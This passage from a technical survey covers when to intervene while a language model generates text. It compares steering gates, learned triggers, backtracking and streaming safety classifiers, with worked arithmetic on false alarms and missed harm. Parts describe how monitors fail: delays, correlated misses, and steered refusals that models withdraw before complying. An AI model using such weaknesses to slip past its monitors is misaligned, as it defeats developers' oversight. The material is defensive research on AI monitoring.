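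Resistance could protect a model against someone who steers it towards harm, though the text written before the correction would remain in the reply. It could also undo helpful steering. A model steered to refuse might begin a refusal, then withdraw it and comply, and a test that checks only the first sentence would count this as a success. Nobody has shown safety vectors being undone this way, and McKenzie and colleagues list it as an open question. Vectors for honesty or refusal may cause fewer restarts, because they are more abstract than the features in that study and don't necessarily take a reply off topic.

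Models do not seem to undo all steering. Vitenko's vector against double-checking kept its effect through long answers, perhaps because it suppresses paragraphs that begin with words such as "Wait", where a correction would start. Such suppression could also stop a model from correcting a real mistake. By contrast, a prompt that tells a model to watch for drift may make it more likely to abandon the behaviour that the developer's steering vector is meant to produce.

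## Deciding during generation when to intervene

Steering a short prefix or every paragraph break follows a schedule set before the reply begins, so it doesn't depend on whether the reply is going well or badly. A gate is a rule that determines at each token whether to intervene, based on what the model has produced so far. Many gates have a budget, which is the share of tokens at which they may intervene.

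### Leverage against evidence

An intervention early in a reply can change more, but there is less evidence at that point that the reply needs one. Trivedi, Surineni and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding*. They had a small model solve problems while a stronger model wrote a short passage at chosen moments. The small model then continued from the combined text. The intervention affects the small model only through the added text, like a prefill in the middle of a reply.

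To choose when to intervene, they built a predictor of failure. At every token they recorded measures of the small model's confidence, such as the entropy of the next-token probabilities (high when many tokens have similar probabilities) and the margin between the two most likely tokens. They summarised 12 such series by their averages, extremes, spread and slope, which with the length of the text gave 85 numbers. They then trained a logistic regression on 400 solutions marked right or wrong to estimate the risk of failure from these numbers.

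The usual score for such a predictor is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher risk than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on the GSM8K word problems, the AUC was 0.60 after 16 tokens, 0.82 after 128 and 0.86 on the whole solution.

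Trivedi and colleagues measured leverage by changing one or eight tokens of the small model's text at different positions and counting how often the final text differed. Changes had less effect the later they were made. This result supports the general pattern, but it doesn't show how fast leverage over the answer declines, since von Recum and colleagues found that altered reasoning often still leads to the same answer.

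By a rough calculation, help at token 16 is a better choice than help at token 128 only if it repairs a failing solution about two thirds more often. About 26 in 100 of this model's solutions fail. Suppose only 30 of every 100 solutions can be helped, and the risk scores of right and wrong solutions follow two bell curves of equal width. Picking the 30 riskiest solutions at token 16 would then reach about 10 of the 26 failures, and picking them at token 128 would reach about 17.

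### Why a single token predicts so little

A model's uncertainty about its next token hardly predicts failure, so it is a poor signal for when to intervene. The AUC was 0.531 for entropy at a single token, 0.474 for the margin, and about 0.50 for changes in either from one token to the next. A model can be confident while following a wrong plan, or hesitate between two phrasings that lead to the same answer.

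The weak signal at one token and the strong signal over a whole solution are compatible. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.531 means that entropy is higher in failing solutions by only about a tenth of its standard deviation. Averaging over *n* independent tokens increases that difference relative to the noise by a factor of √*n*. By this arithmetic, the AUC would be 0.62 after 16 tokens and 0.81 after 128, close to the measured 0.60 and 0.82. The match is partly luck, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent and the predictor uses more than averages. But the arithmetic explains why an alarm based on one token fails while one based on a running record succeeds, and why the record takes time to become useful.

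### What the learned trigger gained

The software computes the risk at each token from the sixteenth on and calls the stronger model when the risk passes a threshold, by default 0.5. It allows at most three calls per solution and waits at least eight tokens between them. Trivedi and colleagues compared this trigger with fixed schedules that insert one passage from the stronger model at a set position. The stronger models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both OpenAI models from 2024. The table gives accuracy for seven of the ten combinations, with the average number of tokens from the stronger model in brackets.

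| Problems | Small model and helper | No help | Best fixed schedule | Learned trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen 0.5B, GPT-4o mini | 48.0% | 69.5% (118) | 89.5% (224) |
| GSM8K | Llama 1B, GPT-4o mini | 47.8% | 75.0% (91) | 88.8% (195) |
| GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B, GPT-4o mini | 74.5% | 86.5% (104) | 91.8% (141) |
| MATH-500 | Llama 1B, GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 19.5% (118) | 30.5% (620) |
| MATH-500 | Qwen 0.5B, GPT-4o | 24.5% | 34.5% (129) | 41.5% (536) |
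| MATH-500 | Qwen 0.5B, GPT-4o mini | 24.5% | 37.5% (130) | 32.0% (612) |
| MATH-500 | Qwen 1.5B, GPT-4o mini | 42.5% | 46.5% (129) | 42.0% (525) |

On GSM8K, the trigger beat the best fixed schedule in all five combinations, by 5.3 to 20.0 points. It also used more help each time, so part of the gain may come from the extra help. With a stricter threshold, the trigger for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model used 91 helper tokens and reached 88.0 per cent, against 86.5 per cent for the schedule with 104, a difference of three answers on 200 problems. Over a wider range of settings, the trigger did better than fixed schedules that used the same amount of help in 16 of 21 comparisons for this model and in 13 of 21 for the Llama model. The trigger therefore has an advantage when the amount of help is equal, but it is smaller than the 5.3 to 20.0 points in the first comparison.

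A further comparison separates choosing which solutions to help from choosing when to help them. A "cascade" lets the small model finish, then gives the whole problem to the helper if the same predictor expects a wrong answer. For the Llama model and GPT-4o mini, the cascade reached 87.8 per cent with 185 helper tokens, and the trigger reached 88.8 per cent with 195, so most of the gain for this pair came from knowing which solutions needed help. Asking the helper to revise the finished solution reached only 59.8 per cent. The cascade has the most evidence to decide with because it waits for the finished solution, and the helper can still change the whole solution because it starts again from the question.

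On the competition problems of MATH-500, the trigger lost in two of five combinations. After 128 tokens the AUC was only 0.57 to 0.59, so many calls were based on poor evidence. The quality of the help also mattered. With the same small model and predictor, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o turned a loss of 5.5 points into a gain of 7.0. But a more accurate model isn't always a better helper. GPT-4.1 solved more GSM8K problems than GPT-4o when working alone, but as a helper it wrote longer passages and spoiled more solutions that had been heading toward a correct answer.

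Trivedi and colleagues recommend the trigger only where the AUC at 128 tokens is at least 0.70 and the helper's passages are short. The AUC condition would have avoided both losses on MATH-500, but it would also have ruled out the three gains there and the largest gain on GSM8K, where the AUC was 0.69. A weak small model fails so often that even a mediocre predictor flags many solutions that need repair.

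### Steering the tokens furthest from the target

A gate for activation steering can measure how far the current state is from the wanted behaviour, which is a more direct signal than uncertainty. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) builds two gates on this idea. The paper keeps the steering vector, layer and strength fixed, so gates with equal budgets differ only in which tokens they steer.

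Both gates use the same direction. Eshraghi and colleagues took the ten sparse-autoencoder features that were most active on texts showing a behaviour compared with neutral texts, and combined them into one vector of length 1. They add a multiple of this vector to produce the behaviour and subtract a multiple to suppress it. The alignment score is the projection of the model's state onto the direction of the wanted change.

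Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) steers a token if its alignment score is below a threshold. The researchers choose how often CFP should steer, then adjust the threshold on separate texts, with steering switched on, until it steers at that rate. CFP doesn't keep track of earlier scores, so it treats a brief dip in an otherwise on-target passage the same as one moment of a long drift.

Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) adds a short memory. At each token it works as follows.

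1. Compute the alignment score, subtract its usual average and divide by its usual standard deviation. Call the result *s*.
2. Compute the error, *e* = *s*\* − *s*, where *s*\* is the desired level, or setpoint.
3. Update a leaky average of past errors: *ē* = (1−β)*ē*(previous) + β*e*.
4. Set the steering probability to *p*₀ + *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ*ē*, replacing anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1.
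5. Steer the token with that probability.

The researchers meet the budget by adjusting the bias *p*₀. In the main experiments, *K*ₚ was 1.0, *K*ᵢ was 0.2, β was 0.2 and the setpoint was 0.75. A β of 0.2 means the average covers roughly the last five tokens.

For example, suppose *p*₀ is 0.1 and the current score is 0.5, so the error is 0.25. If the leaky average was 0.5 because recent tokens were well behind, it falls to 0.45, and the steering probability is 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.44. If the average was zero, the probability is 0.36. With these settings, the probability depends mostly on the current token and only modestly on the average.

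CLABS uses proportional control with an added integral term. Unlike Nguyen and colleagues' PID controller, which accumulates errors across layers and adjusts the intervention's strength, CLABS accumulates errors across tokens and adjusts how often it intervenes.

### The lasting error

To analyse CLABS, Eshraghi and colleagues assume that alignment follows

*s*(*t*+1) = φ*s*(*t*) + (1−φ)*s*₀ + *g* *m*(*t*) + noise

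where φ is the persistence, the share of the current alignment that carries over to the next token, *s*₀ is the level without steering, *g* is the gain from steering one token, and *m*(*t*) is 1 if the gate steers and 0 if it doesn't. As long as the steering probability stays strictly between 0 and 1, and the gains aren't too large, the average error settles at

*e* = ((1−φ)(*s*\* − *s*₀) − *gp*₀) / (1 − φ + *g*(*K*ₚ + *K*ᵢ))

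With φ = 0.8, *g* = 0.5, a setpoint of 1, an unsteered level of 0 and a bias of 0.2, the numerator is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Without feedback, the denominator is 0.2 and the error is 0.50. A proportional gain of 0.6 raises the denominator to 0.5 and cuts the error to 0.20. Adding an integral gain of 0.4 raises the denominator to 0.7 and cuts the error to 0.14. Some error remains because old errors fade from the leaky average.

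The integral term achieves this by steering more often. In the example, the long-run steering probability rises from 0.32 to 0.34. If the budget stays at 0.32, the bias has to fall to 0.12, and the error returns to exactly 0.20. In this linear model, the average alignment depends only on how many tokens the gate steers, not on which ones. Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't predict which gate performs better at a matched budget. If one does, it must be because steering has more effect at some tokens than at others, which only an experiment can show.

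### Comparisons at equal budgets

The experiments steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B toward less toxic, more fearful or sadder text. They compared the two gates with random selection, two gates based on entropy, and one that steers the tokens the sparse autoencoder reconstructs best. On the test prompts, the share of tokens each gate steered was within 4 percentage points of its budget.

At the smallest budgets, CFP and CLABS changed the behaviour two to three times as much as the random and entropy gates. The gap narrowed as the budget grew, because gates that steer nearly every token steer nearly the same ones. When it steered about half the tokens, CLABS produced 89 to 92 per cent of the change in emotion produced by steering every token.

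Eshraghi and colleagues then steered Gemma away from toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a second language model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. The last column shows how often GPT-5 mini, as judge, chose the steered reply over the unsteered one.

| Gate at half budget | Perplexity | Steered reply preferred |
|---|---|---|
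| No steering | 23.0 | – |
| CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% |
| CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% |
| High entropy | 28.1 | 54.0% |
| Rise in entropy | 29.4 | 50.8% |
| Random | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| Every token | 41.2 | 43.2% |

One possible explanation is that CFP and CLABS steered less here. The researchers set the budgets on toxicity prompts, and replies to ordinary instructions are mostly harmless already, so a gate that detects misaligned tokens should fire less often on them. They report steering rates only for the toxicity and emotion prompts. The results for fear suggest this isn't the whole explanation, because ordinary instructions aren't fearful and so leave the gates plenty to steer. For fear, perplexity at half budget was 25.4 for CLABS, 33.1 for the random gate and 48.6 for steering every token.

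The evidence that the memory helps is weaker than the evidence that measuring alignment helps. In the toxicity test on Gemma, with half the tokens steered, a constant steering probability reduced the toxicity score by 0.12. Using only the current error reduced it by 0.21, using only the leaky average by 0.15, and using both by 0.24. Adding the leaky average to the current error therefore gained 0.03, and the standard deviation across three runs was 0.02. For most purposes CFP is nearly as good and has fewer settings to choose.

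### When effects do not fade

The analysis of CLABS assumes that φ is below 1, so that a change in alignment fades from token to token, which is the fading case from control theory. That assumption isn't safe for every kind of output, since Jaca and colleagues saw differences grow once a word had changed. Alignment measured at one layer may return to normal while the changed word continues to affect the reply.

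CLABS also relies on fading to correct overshoot, because its gate can push in only one direction. If alignment rises above the setpoint, the gate can only stop steering while the excess decays. With a persistence of 1.1 in the linear model, a positive excess would keep growing. Constant steering at *g* = 0.5 would also fail to recover a reply whose alignment had fallen below −5, because each step would lose more alignment than the push adds.

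It is also doubtful that the steering probability stays between 0 and 1 as required. The alignment scores have a standard deviation of about 1 on the calibration texts, and with *K*ₚ at 1.0, a difference of one unit is enough to move the probability from 0 to 1. If steered scores have a similar bell-shaped spread, the probability would be held at 0 or 1 for about 60 per cent of tokens at half budget. CLABS would then behave much like CFP with a slightly blurred threshold, which fits the small difference between their results.

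When a model makes a decision only once, both gates may apply most of their steering at the wrong tokens. Toxicity and fear recur in the choice of words throughout a text, so steering can usually still help at an off-target token. But a reply that has already settled on the wrong side is far from the target, so the gates would steer it most when steering has the least effect. Neither gate accounts for how much effect steering can still have. Eshraghi and colleagues didn't test refusals or final answers, so their results shouldn't be extended to such decisions without a timing sweep.

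### Choosing tokens at random

A random gate, which ignores the text, is a surprisingly strong competitor. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, steered each token with a fixed probability. With Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens gave more than 95 per cent of the reduction in toxicity that came from steering all of them. For fear and sadness, steering 70 per cent of tokens gave more than 75 per cent of the full effect. In Gemma, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered, so steering fewer tokens also did less damage to the text.

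These results suggest that a better gate could improve little in some settings when half the tokens are steered, but more when only a tenth or a fifth are. The best steering strength also rose as the share of steered tokens fell. Comparisons that hold the strength fixed, as the tests of CFP and CLABS do, may therefore put sparse random steering at a disadvantage. Retuning the strength for each gate and budget would show how much of the gap with random steering remains.

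The study also tried steering a block of 32 or 64 tokens at the start of the prompt. For fear in the Llama model, with both methods at a probability of 0.5, random steering had about twice the effect of the 32-token block. This is weak evidence on whether early or late steering works better, because the software drew a single random number for each block. Half of the texts therefore received no steering, and the block covered only part of the rest.

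### Uncertainty as a sign of choice

Entropy performed poorly in two of the studies above, yet it was the best signal in a third. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, changed the next-token probabilities directly. They trained a value model, a second network that estimates how good the finished reply will be given the text so far. At a steered token it scores the ten most likely candidates, and the new probability of each candidate *w* is proportional to

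*p*(*w*) exp(*V*(*w*))

Here *V*(*w*) has the same role as in the leverage formula, but it estimates the quality of the finished reply instead of the probability of an outcome.

Reweighting has a large effect only when more than one token is likely. Suppose the better of two tokens has a score 2 points higher than the other. If both start with a probability of 50 per cent, the better one rises to 88 per cent, but if it starts at 1 per cent, it rises only to 7 per cent. A gate that skips low-entropy tokens therefore skips places where reweighting could change little.

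Hu and colleagues compared gates over a range of budgets on harmful requests and ordinary instructions. Steering high-entropy tokens worked best at almost every budget, and steering randomly selected tokens did poorly. Steering only the first tokens was competitive on harmful requests when the budget was small, as expected from shallow safety alignment, but it soon stopped improving as the budget grew and did worse on ordinary instructions. For most models, steering between 20 and 80 per cent of tokens gave the best results. The best entropy threshold was about 1.0 in most settings, a little less than the entropy of a choice between three equally likely tokens. Models were more uncertain when responding to harmful requests, so the same threshold led to more steering on those requests.

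The difference from the CFP study has at least two likely causes. A steering vector changes the internal state and can influence later text even when the next token is certain, so entropy is a less natural guide to where it will work. The entropy gates in that study also used the entropy from the previous step, because they acted in a middle layer, before the model had computed the current probabilities. Trivedi and colleagues used entropy for a different purpose, to predict whether the whole solution would fail, but a token can offer a real choice in a reply that will succeed either way.

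Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later on. Scoring the candidates at every token with a value model as large as the main model takes about ten times the compute of an ordinary forward pass. Steering only 20 per cent of tokens reduces this to about two extra passes per token on average.

### Going back before steering

If evidence of a problem arrives after the best moment to intervene, the software can return to that moment. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, FASB (Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking). After each token, small classifiers read 24 attention heads and estimate the probability that the answer is becoming untruthful. If the average estimate passes a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5, the software deletes the last ten tokens and generates replacements with steering. The steering continues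 to the end of the answer, with a strength proportional to the estimated probability.

The test used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.50 |
| Steer after detection, without going back | 62.11 |
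| Decide from the question alone | 72.55 |
| Steer every answer at a fixed strength | 76.11 |
| Go back ten tokens, then steer | 80.56 |
| Go back ten tokens, then steer at a fixed strength | 82.08 |

Steering after detection did worse than no steering, and going back ten tokens raised the score by 18 points. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a gate can detect a problem and still act too late. One reason may be that steering towards the truth has to work against a false statement already in the text. Deciding from the question alone whether to steer scored between steering after detection and going back ten tokens.

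The answers to such questions are usually short, so going back ten tokens may often reach the opening words. In that case the method resembles Trivedi and colleagues' cascade, which waits for evidence and then starts again. In a long solution, the mistake may lie hundreds of tokens back, and the experiment doesn't show how the software should find it. Going back also causes a problem for anyone who displays text as the model writes it, because the software has to hold back the last ten tokens or withdraw words the user has already read.

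Truthful answers rose from 66.8 to 93.9 per cent, but informative answers fell from 99.5 to 85.8 per cent. Adjusting the intervention's strength to the estimated probability slightly lowered the combined score but improved results on the multiple-choice version of the test.

### Scaling every push

Some methods replace the decision to steer or not with a variable strength. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, trained a small classifier for each steered layer to distinguish states on toxic sentences from states on neutral ones. At every token, the classifier gives a probability *c* that the state is of the toxic kind. If *h* is the original state and *T*(*h*) is the fully steered one, the model continues with

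(1−*c*)*h* + *c* *T*(*h*)

The intervention barely changes the state of a token that looks harmless and acts at nearly full strength on one that looks toxic. If an earlier layer has already moved the state away from toxicity, the intervention is weaker at later layers.

For a fair comparison, each method was judged by the lowest toxicity it could reach while raising perplexity by at most 5 per cent and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3 per cent. Without steering, 29.4 per cent of Qwen 2.5 7B's replies to toxic prompts were toxic. Ordinary vector addition reduced this to 14.2 per cent, and scaling the same vector reduced it to 9.8 per cent. For Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding figures were 18.5, 4.5 and 3.5 per cent. Scaling allowed stronger steering because it steered ordinary text only a little.

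The method needs only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences to train its classifiers, plus 32 examples of the wanted behaviour to learn how to steer. With so few examples, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained each classifier on the average state of a sentence, although it later judges single tokens. If a classifier is poor, its values stay near 0.5 and the method steers every token at about half strength. It has no limit on total steering and no memory of earlier steps, so it can steer hard at every token of a long toxic passage.

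Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, recorded the model's states on prompts where it showed the wanted behaviour. At each token, they apply the largest push that keeps the state within the range of 95 per cent of those examples. If no push brings the state into that range, they use the one that brings it closest. This limits the damage from strong steering, but the method does not check whether steering is needed, so it pushes even a state that is already well inside the range to the edge.

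### What each rule observes and costs

The studies used different models, tasks and interventions, so the table compares what the rules require and not how well they work.

| Rule | What it observes | Extra work during generation | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random gate | Nothing | Almost none | Choice of share and strength |
| CFP | Current internal state | One projection per token | Example texts, a sparse autoencoder, a calibrated threshold |
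| CLABS | Current state and about five recent ones | One projection and a few sums per token | As for CFP, plus a setpoint and gains |
| Dynamic scaling | Current state in each steered layer | One small classifier per layer | About 100 example sentences |
| Entropy gate with value model | Current next-token probabilities | About ten forward passes per steered token | A trained value model |
| FASB | State of selected attention heads | Ten rewritten tokens per return | Several hundred labelled answers |
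| Learned trigger with helper | Uncertainty over the whole text so far | Passages from a stronger model | About 400 solutions marked right or wrong |

The learned trigger needs only the small model's token probabilities and can use a helper that is available only through a public interface. CFP, CLABS, dynamic scaling and FASB need access to internal states, so they can't be used on most closed models unless the provider runs these methods itself.

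Anyone testing a new gate should compare it with a random gate that steers the same measured number of tokens on the same prompts, at a strength tuned for that number. A second control replays the gate's decisions from one reply on a different reply of similar length. This keeps the typical positions and spacing of the interventions but removes any connection with the text. If the replayed decisions work equally well, the gate is only providing a good fixed schedule, which the developer can use without monitoring the model.

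## Drawing up a schedule for a safety intervention

A developer who offers a model to the public needs a schedule that prevents harm without spoiling ordinary replies. Drawing one up takes six steps.

1. Name the unwanted outcome.
2. Work out whether the model decides it once or repeatedly.
3. Find the settled point.
4. Choose an action: steer at the start, check at intervals, rewind or stop.
5. Set the interval between checks.
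6. Test the schedule on whole replies.

### Naming the outcome and finding where it settles

The definition of a harmful reply has to let a human or model judge decide whether a finished reply fits it. If the definition names a subject instead of a harm, the checks will stop safe replies, mostly in a few subjects such as medicine or chemistry. If it is too narrow, people who review the replies that passed will find some they would have stopped.

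Reasonable definitions of "unsafe" also conflict. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of safety classifiers, adds the label "controversial" for texts whose safety depends on the policy. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses unsafe texts or flags safe ones. Counting controversial prompts as unsafe raised a 4-billion-parameter classifier's F1 from 75.3 to 90.9 on one test set and lowered it from 80.2 to 67.9 on another. A developer therefore has to choose the policy before measuring anything.

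Brief steering can show whether the outcome depends on a single decision. If steering a few tokens keeps the whole reply safe, an intervention at the opening may be enough. A developer who mistakes a recurring decision for a single one will see replies that open well but later contain unwanted text. A developer who makes the opposite mistake wastes effort on later interventions, and can detect this by switching them off and checking whether the final outcomes stay the same.

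Developers find the settled point by resampling, and its spread matters more than its average. If half of the unwanted replies settle at token 20 and the rest at token 600, an intervention at the average, token 310, comes too late for half of them. Developers can detect this error by sorting the failures by settled point, because most will be replies that settled early. Rare outcomes are also hard to study on ordinary prompts. If one reply in 1,000 is unwanted, developers need about 3,000 replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one, so they usually need prompts chosen to provoke the behaviour. The settled point on those prompts may differ from the one in real use.

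### Choosing the action

| Action | When it suits | How it fails | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer at the start | The opening decides the outcome | The model returns to the unwanted behaviour | Judges pass the first sentences and fail the last |
| Check at intervals | The outcome can arise anywhere | Unwanted text gets out between checks, or safe text sets off an alarm | Late alarms, or alarms that human readers reject |
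| Rewind and rewrite | The cause lies shortly before the alarm | The software doesn't go back far enough | The same alarm goes off after the rewrite |
| Stop | A rewrite is unlikely to be safe | A false alarm destroys a useful reply | Users rephrase harmless requests |

A check can be a reinserted assistant header every 100 tokens, a gate such as CLABS, a learned trigger or a separate classifier, but when it raises an alarm, one of the other actions must follow. Rewinding also needs a limit. If half of all rewrites go wrong again, three attempts leave one reply in eight unresolved. The software should stop at that point.

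Software can also hold text back until it passes a check. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects tokens in a buffer until they form a sentence. A classifier then checks the reply so far while the model writes the next sentence, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. The user waits for the first sentence, but later checks overlap with the writing. *ADTGuard* (2026) checks every token before releasing it. With a buffer, a late check delays the reply instead of exposing the user to unwanted text, although text that the classifier misses still gets through.

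### The arithmetic of repeated checks

If each check of a safe reply goes wrong with probability *f*, and the errors are independent, *n* checks wrongly stop a share of safe replies equal to

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Even a small error rate adds up over repeated checks. If each check has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a safe reply, checking 5,000-token replies every 100 tokens means 50 checks per reply and wrongly stops 4.9 per cent of safe replies. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, the system stops about 49 safe replies for every unsafe one.

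Longer intervals let out more unwanted text. If the software checks every *k* tokens and each check catches unwanted text with probability *d*, the model writes on average

(*k* + 1)/2 + *k*(1/*d* − 1)

unwanted tokens by the time a check stops it. The table assumes that the classifier's scores on safe and unsafe text follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres four standard deviations apart. The last two columns use a stricter threshold for each interval, so that only 1 per cent of safe replies are wrongly stopped.

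| Tokens between checks | Safe replies stopped, 0.1% error per check | Unwanted tokens written | Error per check for 1% of safe replies stopped | Unwanted tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% | 73 | 0.020% | 98 |
| 25 | 18.1% | 19 | 0.0050% | 34 |
| 1 | 99.3% | 1 | 0.00020% | 4 |

If the threshold stays fixed, checking more often causes far too many false alarms. If the threshold is made stricter to keep the number of false alarms the same, frequent checks still let through less unwanted text than infrequent ones, because the extra checks help more than the stricter threshold hurts. This requires up to 100 times as many checks. It also depends on misses being independent, and a classifier that doesn't recognise one kind of harm will probably miss it at the next check too, however soon that check comes.

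### When errors come together

False alarms are rarely independent. Suppose 1 per cent of safe replies concern a subject that misleads the classifier in 10 per cent of checks, and the rest never trigger a false alarm. The average false alarm rate is 0.1 per cent per check, but running either 50 or 200 checks per reply stops about 1 per cent of safe replies. Shortening the interval between checks therefore stops almost no additional safe replies overall. However, people who ask about that subject almost never get a full answer.

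Published false-alarm rates vary with the material. Yu and colleagues counted a safe reply as a false alarm if the classifier flagged it at any sentence. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model flagged 5.2 per cent of safe replies on XSTest and 45.4 per cent on StreamSafe, a set that includes model reasoning. A single average would hide this difference, so developers should report false alarms by subject and type of text.

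Neighbouring checks also share most of their text, so their errors are correlated. If one false alarm makes another at the next check 50 per cent likely, 200 checks at 0.1 per cent each stop about 10 per cent of safe replies, compared with 18 per cent if errors were independent. This correlation makes the common remedy of waiting for more than one alarm less effective. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a rule that stops a reply only after *k* harmful tokens. A larger *k* reduces false alarms but misses more harm. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut wrong stops to 0.02 per cent if errors were independent, but only to about 5 per cent with this correlation.

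### Checking in two stages

In a two-stage system, the first check uses little compute and runs on everything, while the second uses more and runs only on what the first flags. If the first check flags 4.9 per cent of safe replies and the second wrongly confirms one in 100 of those, the system stops 0.05 per cent of safe replies. If the same words cause false alarms in both checks, so that the second confirms half of the first's false alarms, the system stops 2.4 per cent. The second check can't catch harmful text that the first one missed, which is a reason to set the first threshold low.

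*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal states throughout each reply. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model reads the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. Over a month of real traffic, in which the system recorded its decisions without acting on them, the probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. The ratio is close to one in 100, as in the favourable case above. The paper also reports that the probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other, which makes the probe more useful as a second opinion.

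Using two stages mainly saved compute. In the same comparison, the system used 3.5 per cent as much compute as the previous generation, while the refusal rate fell only from 0.073 to 0.050 per cent. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds about 1 per cent to the compute needed to run a model, compared with 23.7 per cent for the first version.

The probe uses a running average of its scores so that one odd token doesn't stop a reply, but the averaging causes some delay. Cunningham and colleagues used a length of 16 tokens in training. With a plain average of that length, a score that jumps from −4 to +4 has to stay there for nine tokens to make the average positive.

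### How quickly streaming classifiers react

A streaming classifier scores a reply while the model is writing it. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) compares three designs on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate model that reads the text. SingProbe reads internal states that the main model has already computed. ToRA, the paper's own design, runs alongside the main model as a lightly modified copy of its upper layers and shares its weights and key-value cache.

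Each threshold was set so that the classifier flagged at most 5 or 1 per cent of 1,703 safe replies at any point in the reply, so these limits already account for repeated checks. Then 813 unsafe replies were replayed token by token.

| Classifier | Caught, 5% limit | Median delay | Caught, 1% limit | Median delay | Added time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens | 85.9% |
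| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens | 1.6% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8 tokens | 3.5% |

The delays are short, but tightening the limit from 5 to 1 per cent lost about a quarter to a third of the detections. The separate model nearly doubled the time per token here because it was as large as the model it guarded. A small model guarding a large one would add proportionally less time.

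The thresholds, set to limit false alarms to 5 per cent, didn't carry over exactly to other text. On safe replies from another collection, the false-alarm rate was 8.6 per cent for Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8.3 for ToRA and 4.8 for SingProbe. Rates can be far lower on ordinary traffic. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by a team at Ant Group, reports false-alarm rates of 0.01 to 0.04 per cent on replies to mathematics, coding and general questions, at its own threshold. It also reports that SingProbe adds less than 0.5 per cent to the time per token on a larger model.

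The delay figures are approximate. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out that the 813 replies are marked with the first unsafe sentence, so the exact token at which the harm begins is undefined. A classifier can also react too early. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the first unsafe token in 300 replies, and two classifiers trained on token labels, including a version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, tended to stop replies before that token. Stopping early reduces harm when the reply would have turned unsafe, but it will also cut off replies that would have stayed safe.

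*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a more direct test of whether the released text was already harmful, using Anthropic's first version of the classifiers. A language model judged each reply up to the token where the output classifier fired. It judged that part harmful in 1.17 per cent of all attack attempts.

### Detecting harm and predicting it

A classifier can estimate whether harm has already appeared or whether it will appear. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a harmless opening leads to a harmful reply half the time, ordinary training on labels for whole exchanges pushes the opening's score towards 0.5. The classifier has then learned *V* in the leverage formula, the probability of the outcome if nobody intervenes. They changed the training so that the score stays low until harm appears, because their system blocks everything after an alarm.

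A forecast is more useful when the intervention it triggers is mild. The SingProbe team cut off 500 replies at a point where all the text was still safe, recorded the score, and had the model continue each one eight times. The share of unsafe continuations rose from about 2 per cent in the lowest score group to 43 per cent in the highest. Stopping every reply in the highest group would therefore block more safe continuations than unsafe ones, but steering those replies or sampling a different continuation could be worthwhile.

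The team tried the second of these on 16 prompts whose continuations were sometimes safe and sometimes unsafe. The model wrote 24 different passages of 64 tokens for each prompt, and the software discarded the half with the highest scores. Unsafe endings fell from about 76 to 53 per cent, while discarding passages at random made almost no difference. This method intervenes before the settled point, but writing several passages for each prompt multiplies the computation needed for generation.

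### Testing on whole replies

A good score on finished replies doesn't show that a classifier will work during generation. Zibakhsh and colleagues trained one version of ToRA only on labels for complete texts and another with labels at 128 further positions in each reply. Both had an F1 of about 81.5 on finished replies. With the 5 per cent limit on false alarms, the version trained only on complete texts caught 19.9 per cent of unsafe replies during streaming, while the other caught 83.5 per cent. A classifier that scores well on finished replies can also raise many false alarms during streaming. The Qwen3Guard model that flagged 45.4 per cent of safe StreamSafe replies at some sentence had an F1 of 95.3 on the same set when it classified complete replies.

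Replaying stored replies is only a partial test, because the deployed model writes its own text. On stored replies, the smaller SingProbe model and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream both had an F1 of about 85. On text that the small Ant Group model wrote during the test, SingProbe scored 47 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 52. The drop means little, because unsafe replies were rare in that test and other classifiers had labeled the replies by vote, but there was now a five-point gap between the two.

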